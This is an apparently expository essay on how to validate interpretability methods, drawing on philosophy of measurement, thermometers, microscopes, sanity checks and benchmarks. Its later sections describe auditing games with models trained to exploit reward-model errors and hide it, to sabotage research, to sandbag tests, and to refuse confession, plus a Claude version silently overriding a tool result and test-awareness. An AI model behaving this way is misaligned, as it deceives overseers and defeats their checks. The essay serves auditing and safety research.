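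A hypothesis can lead to understanding if it is specific enough to test. The NLA text gave Fraser-Taliente and colleagues the idea that Claude took the user for a Russian speaker. This suggested that removing one cue wouldn't change the reply, and that something in the training data had taught Claude to look for such cues. They needed the edited prompt and the training data to confirm both, and could then predict that repairing the mismatched examples should stop the behaviour.

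## Checks that are independent of the method being checked

NLA text suggested that Claude had mistaken an English speaker for a Russian speaker. The best evidence for this came from mismatched examples in Claude's training data. The NLA had no influence on those examples, so they provided external validation. A good reconstruction score would have been less convincing, because NLAs are trained to get one.

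### A gauge that checks itself

The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Epistemic Circularity* recounts a well-known example of a worthless check, published by the philosopher Jonathan Vogel in 2000. Roxanne's car has a reliable fuel gauge. She trusts the gauge but has no evidence that it is reliable, so she decides to find out. She looks at it, sees that it reads "F", and concludes that the tank is full. She then notes that the gauge read "F" when the tank was full, and counts this as a success. She repeats this for many days, gets a perfect record, and concludes that the gauge is reliable.

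Vogel calls this bootstrapping and uses it against process reliabilism. Roxanne's eyesight is reliable, the gauge is reliable, and so is generalizing from many cases, so reliabilism implies that her conclusion is justified. But she has learned nothing about the gauge, because her record would look just as good if it were stuck on "F".

Stewart Cohen argues that the same problem affects every theory that allows people to learn from a source before they know it is reliable. Requiring them to know this first would avoid the problem, but it threatens to make all knowledge impossible. To find out whether a source is reliable, they need to know that some of its outputs are true, and they can learn this only from that source or from another one, whose reliability they would also have to know first.

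For some sources, the circle may be unavoidable. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, considers someone who wants to show that the senses are reliable by comparing what people believe they see with what is there. Somebody has to look to find out what is there, and a camera doesn't help, because somebody has to look at the photograph. Alston calls such an argument epistemically circular because people can get its premises only by relying on the source being tested, even though the conclusion isn't one of those premises.

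Alston thinks such an argument can still justify its conclusion, as long as people can be justified in believing what they see without first showing that their senses are reliable. But it couldn't persuade anyone who doubted their senses, and Alston later conceded that a believer in crystal balls could argue the same way.

Alston calls a source of belief basic if every otherwise good argument for its reliability has to rely on that source. The senses may be basic, but a fuel gauge isn't, because a driver can check it by filling the tank and seeing how much fuel it takes. Explanation methods aren't basic either, so interpretability researchers don't have to validate a method by its own output.

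Roxanne's check is also worse than Alston's because she uses the same reading twice, so she could never have found a mistake. In Alston's example, one look can conflict with another, and only 97% of the beliefs turn out to be true.

Scoring an explanation method by its own training objective falls somewhere between these cases. An NLA's reconstructions can be poor, so a good score shows that the text carries information about the activation. But the swap of "cat" and "dog" showed that the score can stay the same even when the text is false, so as evidence that the text is true, it has much the same weakness as Roxanne's record.

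Researchers can also make a check circular without training anything. Eftekharizadeh (2026), in *What Would Falsify It?*, warns against choosing the layer where an intervention works and then reporting that it works there.

### Thermometers

Physicists once had a problem like Roxanne's without the option of refilling the tank. NYU's *Inventing Temperature*, a set of lecture notes on Hasok Chang's book of the same name, explains it. Nobody can observe a temperature directly as a number, so a thermometer infers it from something observable, such as the volume of some mercury. This takes a formula:

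temperature = f(volume)

To test the formula, a physicist would have to compare the volume with the true temperature, which would require a thermometer already known to be accurate.

Makers could set thermometers filled with different liquids to give the same readings at the freezing and boiling points of water, but the readings differed in between. When a mercury thermometer read 50°C, one filled with alcohol read 44°C and one filled with water read 26°C.

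In 1772 Jean-André De Luc tried to determine which thermometer fluid was most accurate by mixing hot and cold water in known amounts and calculating what the temperature of the mixture should be. Mercury came closest to the calculated temperature. But the check depended on a disputed theory of heat. The calculation assumed that water needs the same amount of heat for every degree it warms, which John Dalton and others rejected.

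Henri Victor Regnault's test, published in 1847, relied on a much smaller assumption, that a physical property can have only one value in a given situation. Thermometers of the same type should therefore agree with one another, but mercury thermometers made with different kinds of glass didn't. When an air thermometer read 350°C, one mercury thermometer read 354°C and another 360.5°C. Two air thermometers filled with air at different densities never differed by more than 0.3°C, even at about 340°C.

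Regnault used mercury thermometers to make a small correction inside the air thermometers. This apparent circularity was harmless because the errors it could introduce were small and the test was whether the final readings agreed, however he had obtained them.

Regnault's test can rule out a type of thermometer if instruments of that type disagree with each other, but it can't show that a type that passes is accurate, since all air thermometers might err in the same way. If two types had each given consistent readings but differed from each other, the test couldn't have shown which to prefer.

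Sparse autoencoders have trouble passing even this test. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026) point out in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation* that the concepts an autoencoder finds depend on its training data. In one case they cite, a feature for refusing requests, found using chat conversations, did not carry over to web text.

The comparison with temperature is imperfect because a network may not have a single correct list of features, so two autoencoders that disagree might both describe it usefully. Their disagreement is still a problem for anyone who presents one list as *the* concepts in the network.

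### Microscopes

In 1800 the anatomist Xavier Bichat wouldn't allow a microscope in the laboratory. Ian Hacking's 1983 chapter *Microscopes* explains that this was sensible, because microscopes of the time mostly showed artefacts, things created by the instrument or the preparation of the sample. As late as the 1860s, scientists were debating whether certain globules belonged to living tissue, and the globules turned out to be artefacts.

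Hacking describes how biologists now tell real structures from artefacts. Electron microscopes show small dots, called dense bodies, in blood platelets. Richard Skaer expected to prove that the dots were artefacts. He placed slices of platelet on a metal grid with a letter in each square, so that he could find the same spot again, and photographed them with an electron microscope. He then examined the same slices with a fluorescence microscope, which picks up light that the stained sample gives off. The dots were in exactly the same places, and within five minutes Skaer had accepted that they were real.

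The two microscopes work on unrelated physical principles. Hacking thinks it would be a "preposterous coincidence" if both created the same pattern of false dots.

The way the grid is made provides a second argument. Its makers draw a large grid in ink, shrink it photographically and deposit metal on the result, so they know what a microscope should show. A dozen unrelated kinds of microscope all show the lines and letters they drew.

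Hacking admits that agreement between microscopes isn't conclusive. It is also evidence only that something is there. "Dense body" means something that shows up in an electron microscope, and biologists need chemistry to find out what a dense body is or does. Similarly, if two interpretability methods pick out the same direction in a network's activations, that is a reason to think the direction isn't an artefact, but not a reason to think its label is right.

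### When instruments share an error

Stegenga and Menon (2017), in *Robustness and Independent Evidence*, use probabilities to show when agreement is strong evidence. The strength of a piece of evidence for a hypothesis is its likelihood ratio:

likelihood ratio = probability of the evidence if the hypothesis is true / probability of the evidence if it is false

Suppose biologists think there is a 20% chance that some dots are real, which is odds of 1 to 4. A microscope would show the dots with probability 0.8 if they were real and 0.2 if they weren't, a likelihood ratio of 4. Seeing the dots should therefore multiply the odds by 4, making them 1 to 1, or 50%. If a second microscope is equally good and makes its mistakes independently, seeing the dots there too should multiply the odds by 4 again, making them 4 to 1, or 80%. But if it makes exactly the same mistakes as the first, it was certain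 to show the dots once the first had, whether or not they were real, so the biologists should stay at 50%. Roxanne's record has a ratio of 1 even on its own, because she would have got it whether or not the gauge worked.

Instruments can share an error without anyone noticing. In the 1950s and 1960s, biologists believed they had found a new structure inside bacteria, which Philip Fitz-James named the mesosome. He saw it in samples preserved in several ways, through both electron and light microscopes, and reported seeing it in living bacteria too. Other researchers purified mesosomes and tried to work out what they did. Most scientists eventually concluded that sample preparation had created the mesosomes.

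*Defending Robustness* (1994) reports the historian Nicolas Rasmussen's view that this case discredits agreement as a test of what is real, because micrographs had seemed to support mesosomes for 15 years. Stegenga and Menon conclude more narrowly that methods may share well-established assumptions, such as the theory of light, but that it is dangerous to share one that could easily be wrong, as the biologists did when they trusted their ways of preserving bacteria.

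Interpretability researchers may have a similar problem with language models, which often label the features of sparse autoencoders. Language models also write the summaries that NLAs start from and judge the results. If they tend to describe activations as though they were human thoughts, several methods could report the same thought even though the network isn't having it. Using a different company's model as the judge helps only if that model doesn't share the tendency.

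### Controls with nothing to find

If a method gives the same explanation regardless of what a network has learned, it can't show what the network has learned. Researchers can test for this by replacing the network's trained weights with random ones and checking whether the explanation changes.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo and colleagues took trained image classifiers and replaced their weights, the numbers set during training, with random ones, starting at the output and working back through the layers. By the end, the networks had lost everything they had learned, so a map of what mattered to their decisions should have looked quite different. Plain gradient maps did change, but some popular methods, including guided backpropagation, still produced a crisp outline of the object. These methods were acting partly as edge detectors, so their outlines mostly reflected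 what was in the photograph rather than what the network had learned.

A method that fails this test has a serious problem, but passing is only weak evidence that a method works. A program that turned a network's weights into an image of random static would pass, because the image would change completely whenever the weights changed.

In 2025 Heap and colleagues applied the same idea to sparse autoencoders. They trained autoencoders on transformers with random weights, used a language model to label the features, and scored how well the labels predicted when each feature would be active. The scores were similar to those for trained transformers.

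Defenders of autoencoders can fairly reply that different words produce different activations even in a random transformer, so a feature that responds to "Tuesday" may be genuine and easy to label. But if labels score about as well on networks that have learned nothing, a high score can't show what a trained network has learned.

Eftekharizadeh asked whether language models draw on the real cause of an answer when they explain it. Each model received multiple-choice questions with a sentence saying that an expert had chosen a particular wrong option. Across 2,116 questions, this sentence raised the rate at which three of the four models gave that option by 64 to 68 percentage points. When asked to explain their answers, three of the four models attributed them to the expert in at most 1.8% of cases, and the other did so in 6.4%.

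A model might still use the expert's choice internally when its explanation doesn't mention it. Eftekharizadeh therefore looked for a direction in the activations that identified the option the expert had named. In the strongest case, the R² was 0.95, where 1 is perfect. Changing the activations along that direction affected the model's next-word probabilities more than changing them along a random direction with matching geometry.

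Eftekharizadeh then fitted another direction by exactly the same procedure, but with the labels scrambled, so that it couldn't represent which option the expert had named. It produced 61% to 76% of the same effect. What counts as evidence is the difference:

specificity = effect of the real direction − effect of the scrambled direction

This leaves only 24 to 39 percent of the first effect. Eftekharizadeh concluded that the experiment didn't establish that the models use the expert's choice when they explain themselves. It also didn't rule this out, since the information could take a route that nobody tested.

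The fourth model passed on one measure, but Eftekharizadeh also reported two other possible explanations for the pass. The real and scrambled directions had changed the model's activations by different amounts, and changing the option that the expert named also changed whether the expert agreed with the model's answer.

### Controls with something to find

A method may find nothing because nothing is there or because it can't detect what is there. A positive control, such as the lettered grid, is a case in which the method should succeed. If the method fails on the control, then finding nothing elsewhere is very weak evidence that nothing is there.

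*Calibrating Interpretability Instruments Before Trusting Their Verdicts* (Reblitz-Richardson, 2026) gives an example from research on refusal and moral judgement in language models. One test measured how much of a direction lies within a "moral subspace", the space spanned by three directions extracted from texts with moral content. The score is 1 if all of the direction lies within the subspace and 0 if none does.

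The positive controls were moral directions, each measured against a subspace built without it. Just before the model OLMo-3-7B-Instruct begins its answer, they scored 0.40 to 0.47. The top 5% of random directions scored above 0.557, so the moral directions did not stand out from random ones. If a researcher had measured only the refusal direction and got a low score, it would have looked like evidence that refusal is unrelated to morality.

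The test failed because the activations at that point vary in very few directions. Reblitz-Richardson estimates how many with the participation ratio:

participation ratio = (sum of the variances)² / sum of the squared variances

Here each variance measures how much the activations vary along one of several perpendicular directions. Two variances of 1 give 2² / 2 = 2, because the activations vary equally along both directions. Variances of 9 and 1 give 10² / 82 ≈ 1.2, because nearly all the variation is along one direction. For OLMo, the result was 14.7. In a space of about 14.7 dimensions, a three-dimensional subspace contains on average 3/14.7, or about a fifth, of the squared length of a random direction. The square root of this is 0.45, about what the moral directions scored.

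A positive control requires a known right answer, and researchers can easily use the answer to a different question. Zhou, Huang and Li (2026), in *Position*, tested five explanation methods on networks that predict where certain proteins bind to DNA. They compared each method's highest-ranked stretch of DNA with the binding site found in laboratory experiments. They chose two proteins, CTCF and MAX, as cases where any valid method must succeed. With one of the networks, the median overlap for CTCF was above 0.5 for every method, where 1 is a perfect match. For MAX it was only 0.2 to 0.4, and for two harder proteins nearly all scores were close to zero.

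The methods may have missed the binding sites because the networks didn't rely on them. If a network predicts binding from the general chemical make-up of a long stretch of DNA, a faithful explanation should miss the binding site. Zhou and colleagues therefore also hid the positions that each method ranked highest and checked whether the network's prediction changed. For the two harder proteins, the prediction hardly changed with any of the methods, so they don't seem to have found what the network relied on either. A cleaner positive control would use a network whose workings researchers already know, perhaps because they planted a behaviour in it.

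### Agreement between explanation methods

Zhou and colleagues found little agreement among explanation methods. This makes it harder to apply Hacking's argument, which might suggest running several methods and believing whatever they agree on. They used each method to rank the positions in each DNA sequence by importance, then compared the rankings on a scale where 1 means identical order and 0 means no relation. The most similar pair of methods averaged 0.373, and one pair averaged slightly below zero.

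The methods agreed more about the 20 most important positions. DeepLIFT and Integrated Gradients agreed most, with an average of 49.4% of the positions on at least one of their lists appearing on both. This corresponds to about 13 shared positions out of 20.

But these two methods are closely related. Sarpong and Commey (2026) note in *Local Additive Feature Attribution* that one version of DeepLIFT gives the same results as Integrated Gradients when the changes to the input are small enough. Agreement between the two methods is therefore more like agreement between two air thermometers than between Skaer's two microscopes.

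Disagreement between attribution methods is also hard to interpret, because they may not be measuring the same thing, whereas Skaer was looking for the same dots with both microscopes. Sarpong and Commey cite an earlier comparison of six methods on four tasks, in which the median correlation between rankings was below 0.5. They argue that different methods often address different questions. To measure how much a word mattered, for example, a method has to compare the sentence with something else, such as a blank, an average sentence or the same sentence with another word. Each comparison can give a different correct answer.

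Agreement between methods is more informative when they work differently but support the same specific claim. An attribution graph and an NLA both suggested that Claude represents the word "rabbit" before it writes the second line of the carrot couplet, and the two methods have few obvious sources of error in common. However, researchers used them on different versions of Claude, and the graph result was already well known when they tried the NLA. They could have chosen the couplet because they expected the NLA to do well on it.

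### Choosing the test before seeing the answer

Passing even a good control is weak evidence if researchers can keep changing the experiment until it passes. Suppose an intervention has no real effect, but random variation makes it look successful 5% of the time. Someone who tries it at five strengths in each of 32 layers runs 160 tests and can expect about eight to look successful. A paper that reports only the best result will look convincing.

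Eftekharizadeh guarded against this by dividing the questions into three sets. Eftekharizadeh used the first to develop the experiments and the second to fix the remaining choices, such as the layer, then analysed the third once, using rules that were already settled. The layer had to be one where the activations represented the expert's choice, and Eftekharizadeh did not consider the effect of the intervention when choosing it. The paper also reports two approaches that Eftekharizadeh abandoned during development.

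Such care seems to be rare, at least in genetics. Zhou and colleagues surveyed 3,575 papers from 2010 to 2025 that used interpretability methods on biological data such as DNA, proteins and gene activity. Of these, 86% used a single method. Nearly half judged the explanations by looking at them, and only 2.81%, or about 100 papers, tested them with laboratory experiments. Most reported one to three cases where the explanation matched known biology and typically didn't mention whether there were any failures.

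With those habits, even a poor method can look good. A method that is right 10% of the time will succeed about 20 times in 200 attempts, and a paper needs only three successes. Zhou and colleagues want researchers to report failures as systematically as clinical trials report side effects.

The survey used a language model to extract this information from the papers. One of the researchers checked 100 randomly chosen papers by hand and agreed with the model 98% of the time. Readers can therefore trust the survey's main figures without knowing how the model extracted the information.

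### Proposed standards

Lee and colleagues propose three standards for interpretability claims. A claim should be falsifiable, meaning that some test could prove it wrong. It should be reproducible, so that researchers find the same thing on repeated runs and on different kinds of input. And it should be predictive, meaning that it says what the network will do in new situations. They rate four families of methods:

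| Method | Falsifiable | Reproducible | Predictive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sparse autoencoders | Maybe | No | Maybe |
| Concept bottlenecks | Yes | Maybe | No |
| Attention | No | No | No |
| Probes | Maybe | Yes | Maybe |

A concept bottleneck makes a network reach its answer through concepts that experts have chosen, such as features of an X-ray. "Attention" means using a network's attention patterns as an explanation.

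Lee and colleagues based these ratings on their own judgement, not on an experiment, and the ratings are rather coarse. The same method can support both falsifiable and unfalsifiable claims. For example, it is hard to refute the claim that a neuron represents professionalism, but easy to test the claim that it will be active on any sentence about a doctor.

An example from Lee and colleagues shows why prediction matters. A network translating "the doctor" into Spanish has to choose a gender. A neuron that makes it choose the masculine is active whenever the sentence is about a doctor, which looks like bias. But suppose all the doctors in the training data are men, and all the men are doctors. Then the neuron could equally represent "male", and further tests on similar sentences can't show which interpretation is right. The two interpretations make different predictions about a sentence that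 says the doctor is a woman.

Reblitz-Richardson sets a standard for the measurements themselves, because a broken measurement usually returns a believable number instead of an error message. In one model, a single dimension held 59% of the variation in the activations. Random directions then scored so highly on the test for morality that nothing could have stood out from them. Reblitz-Richardson recommends trying each measurement on a series of positive controls, confirming it with a different kind of check, calculating in advance whether the experiment is large enough to detect the effect, and reporting whether the measurement was taken before or after the layer where the model's answer became fixed. This advice is sensible, but it comes from a single research programme, in which each type of failure appeared in only one or two of the four models.

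Eftekharizadeh's standard is the most specific, because it pairs each common kind of evidence with the control most likely to expose it:

- If a few parts of a network seem responsible for an effect, compare them with other parts that are equally important in general.
- If copying an activation from one run into another changes the output, copy one that carries different information and see whether it changes the output just as much.
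- If a direction seems to represent something, fit another direction to scrambled labels.

Anyone running such experiments could adopt these controls now. Passing them wouldn't prove a claim, as the fourth model showed, but a claim that hasn't been tested with the relevant control has an obvious rival explanation.

### What makes a check independent

A check is independent of an explanation method if the mistakes that would make the method's claim false wouldn't also help the claim pass the check. Using different software or a different team makes a check independent only if it removes the source of those mistakes. Independence also depends on the claim. For example, a claim about what an activation does in the network needs a check whose result would be different if the activation did something else.

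## Tests on networks whose workings are known, and what they show about others

The most direct way to check a claim about what part of a network does is to compare it with the right answer. Nobody has the right answers for a large language model trained in the ordinary way, so researchers build networks whose workings they already know and test whether an explanation method finds what they put there. It is harder to tell whether a method that does well on these networks will do well on others.

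### Where the right answers come from

We can be surest how a network works when it was built from a known program instead of trained. A compiler called Tracr takes a short program and calculates the weights of a transformer that carries it out. One such program reads a string of letters and gives, at each position, the fraction of the letters so far that are "x". For x, a, x, x, the output is 1, 1/2, 2/3, 3/4. In a two-layer transformer for this program, an MLP in the first layer marks each x, and an attention head in the second layer averages the marks so far.

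Compiled networks have weights quite unlike those of trained ones, so a method might succeed on them for reasons that don't apply to trained networks. InterpBench, a collection of test networks, uses more realistic transformers, which are trained to implement a known program in a chosen circuit. The training penalises a network when it departs from the program under interchange interventions, and when parts outside the circuit affect its output.

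In *Can Language Model Agents be Helpful Circuit Explainers in Mechanistic Interpretability?*, Khan, Kohli and colleagues (2026) used 84 of these networks to test whether language-model agents can explain a circuit once they know where it is. The agents examined each component, proposed a role for it, and ran interventions to test the proposal. The best agent picked the right label from a list of five for 79% of the 163 components. Always picking the most common label would have scored 44%. The agents' written descriptions were less accurate, with a top score of 0.59 out of 1. The stronger agents usually began with reasonable hypotheses but planned incomplete tests or wrote code that failed. Khan and colleagues left out the well-known circuit for sentences like the one about Mary and John, because an agent might remember the published explanation.

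For attribution maps, researchers can find the right answer by removing part of the input and watching the output. In one set of artificial bird pictures, they can delete the wings without leaving a hole. If a network's score for a species falls from 0.9 to 0.3, then

importance of the wings = 0.9 − 0.3 = 0.6

If the score doesn't change, the importance is 0, even if the wings distinguish the species, because importance measures what the network relied on. In *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods*, Miró-Nicolau, Spinnato and Guidotti (2026) extended this approach to black-and-white images, tables and time series. They tested nine widely used methods and found significant limitations.

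To get an answer key for a large language model, researchers train an existing model further until it has some unusual behaviour, such as subtly favouring Russia's interests. This key is less complete, because the researchers know what they taught the model but not which activations are responsible. They can check a claim that the model favours Russia, but not a claim about how it does so.

### What the benchmarks measure

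Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, introduced a benchmark with two parts. In the first, a method has to find the circuit for a task, and its score depends on how much of the network's performance the circuit recovers. Since larger circuits can recover more, researchers test a range of sizes, starting at 0.1% of the network's connections, and calculate

distance = average over sizes of |1 − share recovered|

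*Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025) gives the latest results. A perfect score is 0, and random circuits scored about 0.7. On sentences like the one about Mary and John, the best methods scored between 0.01 and 0.03 on each of four language models. On difficult school science questions, the best score for Llama-3.1 8B was 0.18.

These scores show that a circuit can stand in for the network, but in the XOR experiments thousands of different explanations could do that. Mueller and colleagues therefore trained one network to contain a known circuit for the Mary and John task. They scored each method on how well it ranked the connections that are really in the circuit above the rest, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. One variant of a method called edge attribution patching scored 0.78 and another scored 0.71. On GPT-2 Small, where nobody planted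 the circuit, the score is a distance, so lower is better. There the order was reversed, with the first variant at 0.29 and the second at 0.03. One planted network isn't enough to decide which score to trust, but the reversal suggests that a method can be better at imitating a network's behaviour without being better at finding the right parts. *CircuitKIT* (2026), which describes a toolkit for such experiments, also reports that different measures of a circuit's quality need not agree.

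The second part of the benchmark tests whether a method can find where a network stores a particular fact, such as which country a city is in, so that researchers can change that fact alone. Mueller and colleagues got the best results from a method that learns from labelled examples, and found that sparse autoencoder features did no better than individual neurons. A later team made significant gains with nonlinear maps, but Sutter and colleagues had already shown that such maps can match an algorithm to an untrained network. Their maps did badly on unfamiliar names, however, and the benchmark's private test for the Mary and John task uses new names, which guards against such matches to some extent.

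SAEBench is a collection of tests for sparse autoencoders. In *Are Sparse Autoencoder Benchmarks Reliable?*, Chanin (2026) checked whether the tests work. One test starts with a probe trained on misleading examples, such as a set in which all the doctors are men. Researchers switch off the features most associated with gender and measure how much of the probe's bias disappears. When Chanin switched off 500 features at a time, the autoencoders scored worse the longer they had trained. Chanin also trained autoencoders on artificial activations made from 16,384 known directions. When the test switched off many features, the autoencoders that had recovered the directions better tended to score lower. Chanin recommends abandoning this test and a related one.

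The other tests were better but often couldn't separate similar autoencoders. Chanin trained four variants of one design three times each, and only seven of 34 measures reliably distinguished the variants. Four of those seven measured reconstruction. Another test measures whether a feature's written label, which is the part people read, predicts when the feature will be active. Chanin couldn't check that test against the known directions, because artificial directions have no meaning to put into words.

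AxBench measures how well a method controls what a model writes. Researchers strengthen a feature while the model answers a request, and another model rates the answer from 0 to 2 for fluency, for following the request, and for including the intended concept. The overall score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer that gets 0 on any of them gets 0 overall. In 2025, AxBench reported that simple methods beat sparse autoencoders, and that asking for the concept in the prompt worked best.

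Jørgensen and Hansen (2026), in *Steering LLMs?*, argue that this result was unfair to the autoencoders. They chose and labelled features using the tags people put on Stack Exchange posts, such as "baseball". Steering with these features came close to LoRA, a common form of light retraining, but didn't match prompting. They also tuned the strength of each feature separately, which the original benchmark had not done, so better labels may not explain the whole improvement. If strengthening a "baseball" feature makes a model write about baseball, that is good evidence for the label, but weaker evidence about what the feature does when it isn't being strengthened.

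*AIMO Interpretability Challenge* (2026) objects that highly controlled benchmarks reveal little about the most capable models. Its organisers want to know whether interpretability methods can be used to determine if a model solves hard reasoning problems by a stable method or by a strategy that fails when the problem changes. Researchers can check the answer by changing the problems, so this test works on models trained in the ordinary way. But it covers only claims that have consequences for performance.

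### Auditing games

In an auditing game, one group plants a behaviour in a language model and another group tries to discover it. In the best-known game, Samuel Marks and colleagues (2025) gave a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 a hidden objective. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study of 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes that include chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to conceal that it was doing so. Four teams of people investigated the model, and *AuditBench* (Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues, 2026) reports that three of them found the objective.

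Anthropic's *Building and evaluating alignment auditing agents* describes an AI agent that can play the same game repeatedly, which people can't do fairly because they know the answer after the first time. A single agent won 13% of the time under realistic conditions and tended to fixate on early ideas. Combining the findings of many agents raised the rate to 42%. Anthropic used this game to develop the agent, so the agent may do worse on other models.

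Fraser-Taliente and colleagues note that the agents could win with a sparse autoencoder only if its training data included the invented documents. An engineer looking for an unknown problem may not have the relevant documents, or there may not be any.

In May 2026, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues gave an agent an NLA trained only on general text. Noticing the model's odd habits, such as adding chocolate to recipes, wasn't enough to win. The agent had to show that the model knew these habits exploited known errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with an NLA won 12% to 15% of the time without seeing any training data, while agents without one won less than 3% of the time, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical win, the agent asked for a recipe, got one that included chocolate, and found NLA text that linked the chocolate to known biases of reward models. But when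 agents could search the part of the training data that contained the invented documents, searching worked well by itself and the NLA added nothing.

This is a real improvement, although the agents still failed at least 85% of the time. They also benefited from earlier research on this model, which had found a feature for reward-model bias just before the middle of the network. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues placed the NLA there. When they placed it two-thirds of the way up, as in their main experiments on Claude, its text often mentioned the model's particular habits but not reward models. An auditor of a new model wouldn't have such research to go on and could easily choose the wrong layer.

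One game can't show how a tool performs in general, so Sheshadri and colleagues built 56 models with 14 different hidden behaviours. Some flatter every user, while others give only positive feedback to Anthropic researchers. An agent investigated each model 16 times with each set of tools and could submit ten guesses. It succeeded 35.5% of the time with ordinary conversation alone and 58.0% with the best tool. That tool had a second model write many openings for the audited model to continue as plain text, outside the usual chat format, without using the audited model's internals.

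Interpretability tools helped in some cases. For a model that was sceptical of AI regulation, the agent succeeded in 1 run out of 16 using conversation alone, 8 with a sparse autoencoder and 14 with an activation oracle. In other cases the tool found the right clue but the agent ignored it. One model, for example, cheated on programming problems by writing in the answers to the test cases. The autoencoder showed features for competitive programming problems, which a test of the tool alone would have counted as a success, but the agent went on asking generic questions about puzzles and code.

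Two smaller games had different results. Treutlein, Bowman and colleagues (2026), in *Pre-deployment auditing can catch an overt saboteur*, gave an auditor five models, three of which they had trained to sabotage Anthropic's work. The auditor classified all five correctly within two hours, partly by reading the most suspicious of about 2,100 transcripts. The automated summary and scores exposed only one saboteur. *Auditing Games for Sandbagging* (2025) describes a game in which some models deliberately did badly on tests of ability. The investigators classified one model out of five correctly, then two out of five when they could also retrain the models. Random guessing would get 2.5 right on average. One likely reason for the difference is that nobody had trained the saboteurs to hide, while the creators of the sandbagging models had made them imitate weaker models.

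### Which cases fix a method's reliability?

Process reliabilism ties justification to a process's success rate, but every belief comes from many processes at once. Suppose Smith looks out of a window on a sunny afternoon, sees a maple, and believes there is a maple outside. Smith has used vision, vision in good light, and a way of recognising trees by their leaves, each with its own success rate. In 1998, the philosophers Earl Conee and Richard Feldman argued that reliabilists have no principled way to say which rate counts, a difficulty known as the generality problem.

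Very broad and very narrow classes both give absurd results. If the process is "vision", a glimpse in the dark justifies a belief as well as a clear view does. If the process includes every detail of the occasion, it may have happened only once, so its success rate is 100% if the belief is true and 0% if it is false.

An interpretability tool's test score raises the same problem. Sheshadri and colleagues planted each behaviour in two ways, using either conversations that demonstrate it or documents that describe it. They then trained the models not to confess, again in two ways. One was to imitate answers that gave nothing away, and the other also treated confessions as examples to avoid. On average, adding an interpretability tool to ordinary conversation changed the agent's success rate as follows:

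| How researchers planted the behaviour | How they discouraged confession | Change in success rate |
|---|---|---|
| Documents | Imitation | +6.7 percentage points |
| Conversations | Imitation | Almost none |
| Documents | Imitation and avoidance | −3.5 points |
| Conversations | Imitation and avoidance | −3.8 points |

If an engineer uses these tools on a new model and finds nothing, how likely the tools were to help depends on which row the model resembles. A model whose behaviour arose in ordinary training doesn't clearly belong in any row.

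Some philosophers reply that context determines the right class. That seems correct for the engineer, who is deciding whether to release a particular model and so cares about similar models with the kinds of hidden behaviour it might really have. But knowing the right class doesn't provide a success rate for it. The engineer has to use a rate from another class and, as with the mercury thermometer in extreme cold, needs some idea of how the tool works to judge whether the differences between the classes matter.

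### How planted behaviours may differ from natural ones

Planted behaviours may be easier to find because training a model on one narrow thing leaves unusually clear traces. Sheshadri and colleagues cite Julian Minder and colleagues (2025), who found that simple interpretability methods could reveal what some of these models had been trained on. A behaviour that developed gradually, over months of training on many kinds of data, might not leave such clear traces.

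Researchers also often give the model a description of its own behaviour. Before Sheshadri and colleagues trained their models not to confess, the models trained on documents confessed in about 51% of their answers to test prompts, while those trained on conversations confessed in about 9%. The model in Marks's game was trained on many invented documents about errors in reward models, which gave the NLA a phrase to find. A model could learn to exploit such errors without being trained on descriptions of them. An auditor looking for the phrase "known reward model biases" might then find nothing, because nothing inside the model would correspond to it.

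Tests of methods for finding circuits have a similar problem. Researchers who train a network to contain a chosen circuit penalise it for using anything else, while ordinary networks often have backups and shortcuts, such as Claude's direct route from "Dallas" to "Austin". A method tested only on networks with one route may do worse on networks with two.

Some of the differences make planted behaviours harder to find. All five models in the sabotage game, including the two harmless ones, misbehaved more than Anthropic's released models. Because of this, the automated agent missed two of the three saboteurs. Treutlein and colleagues think the agent would have caught all three if it had compared them with the released Claude Sonnet 4.5. But the saboteurs also sabotaged some work unrelated to Anthropic, which made them easier to catch.

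Some evidence comes from behaviours that nobody planted. An early version of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes received a wrong result from a calculation tool and reported the right answer without mentioning the conflict. In one example, the tool returned 492 and Claude reported 491. NLA text suggested that Claude had worked out 491 in advance and relied on its own answer, and an attribution graph supported this. Such cases show that NLAs can be useful on real problems, but not how often NLAs miss them, because only problems that someone noticed become case studies.

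### When nobody can look up the answer

The claim that a model believes it is being tested is even harder to check, because nobody can observe the belief. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore changed things that should make the belief more or less likely, and checked whether the NLA text changed accordingly. They sampled 50 tokens from each of Claude Opus 4.6's responses and counted the response as test-aware if the NLA text for any of those tokens indicated awareness of being tested.

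- **Comparing tests with ordinary use.** The NLA indicated awareness on 26% of problems in SWE-bench Verified, a coding test, and in 16% of cases in a test of destructive coding. In ordinary conversations the rate was below 1%.
- **Changing Claude's activations.** They took the difference between Claude's activations on a prompt stating that it was in a test and on a matched prompt. Adding this difference raised the measured awareness on all six tests they tried, and subtracting it lowered the rate.
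- **Making tests more realistic.** They rewrote an exam question in chemistry, for example, as a message from someone who had just made the compound in a laboratory. Across 11 rewritten tests, measured awareness stayed the same or fell, though several of the differences were small enough to be noise.

This is good evidence that the NLA text responds to something related to being tested, including when Claude doesn't mention it. But it doesn't show that the text is accurate, since a thermometer with a slipped scale also gives a higher reading when heated.

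Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that their percentages aren't calibrated. The 26% partly reflects the decision to read 50 tokens. If each token independently had a 0.6% chance of producing a mention of testing, 50 tokens would give

1 − 0.994⁵⁰ ≈ 26%

and 100 tokens would give 45%, although nothing about Claude had changed.

The results also don't show that the NLA detects a belief. Rewriting a test changes how test-like the prompt looks, so a tool that only recognised the style of exam questions would pass the first and third checks. The second check is more informative because the prompt stays the same. But the researchers added a direction found using a prompt about testing, so the NLA's output may only reflect the topic they put in. None of the three checks shows whether the state affects what Claude does.

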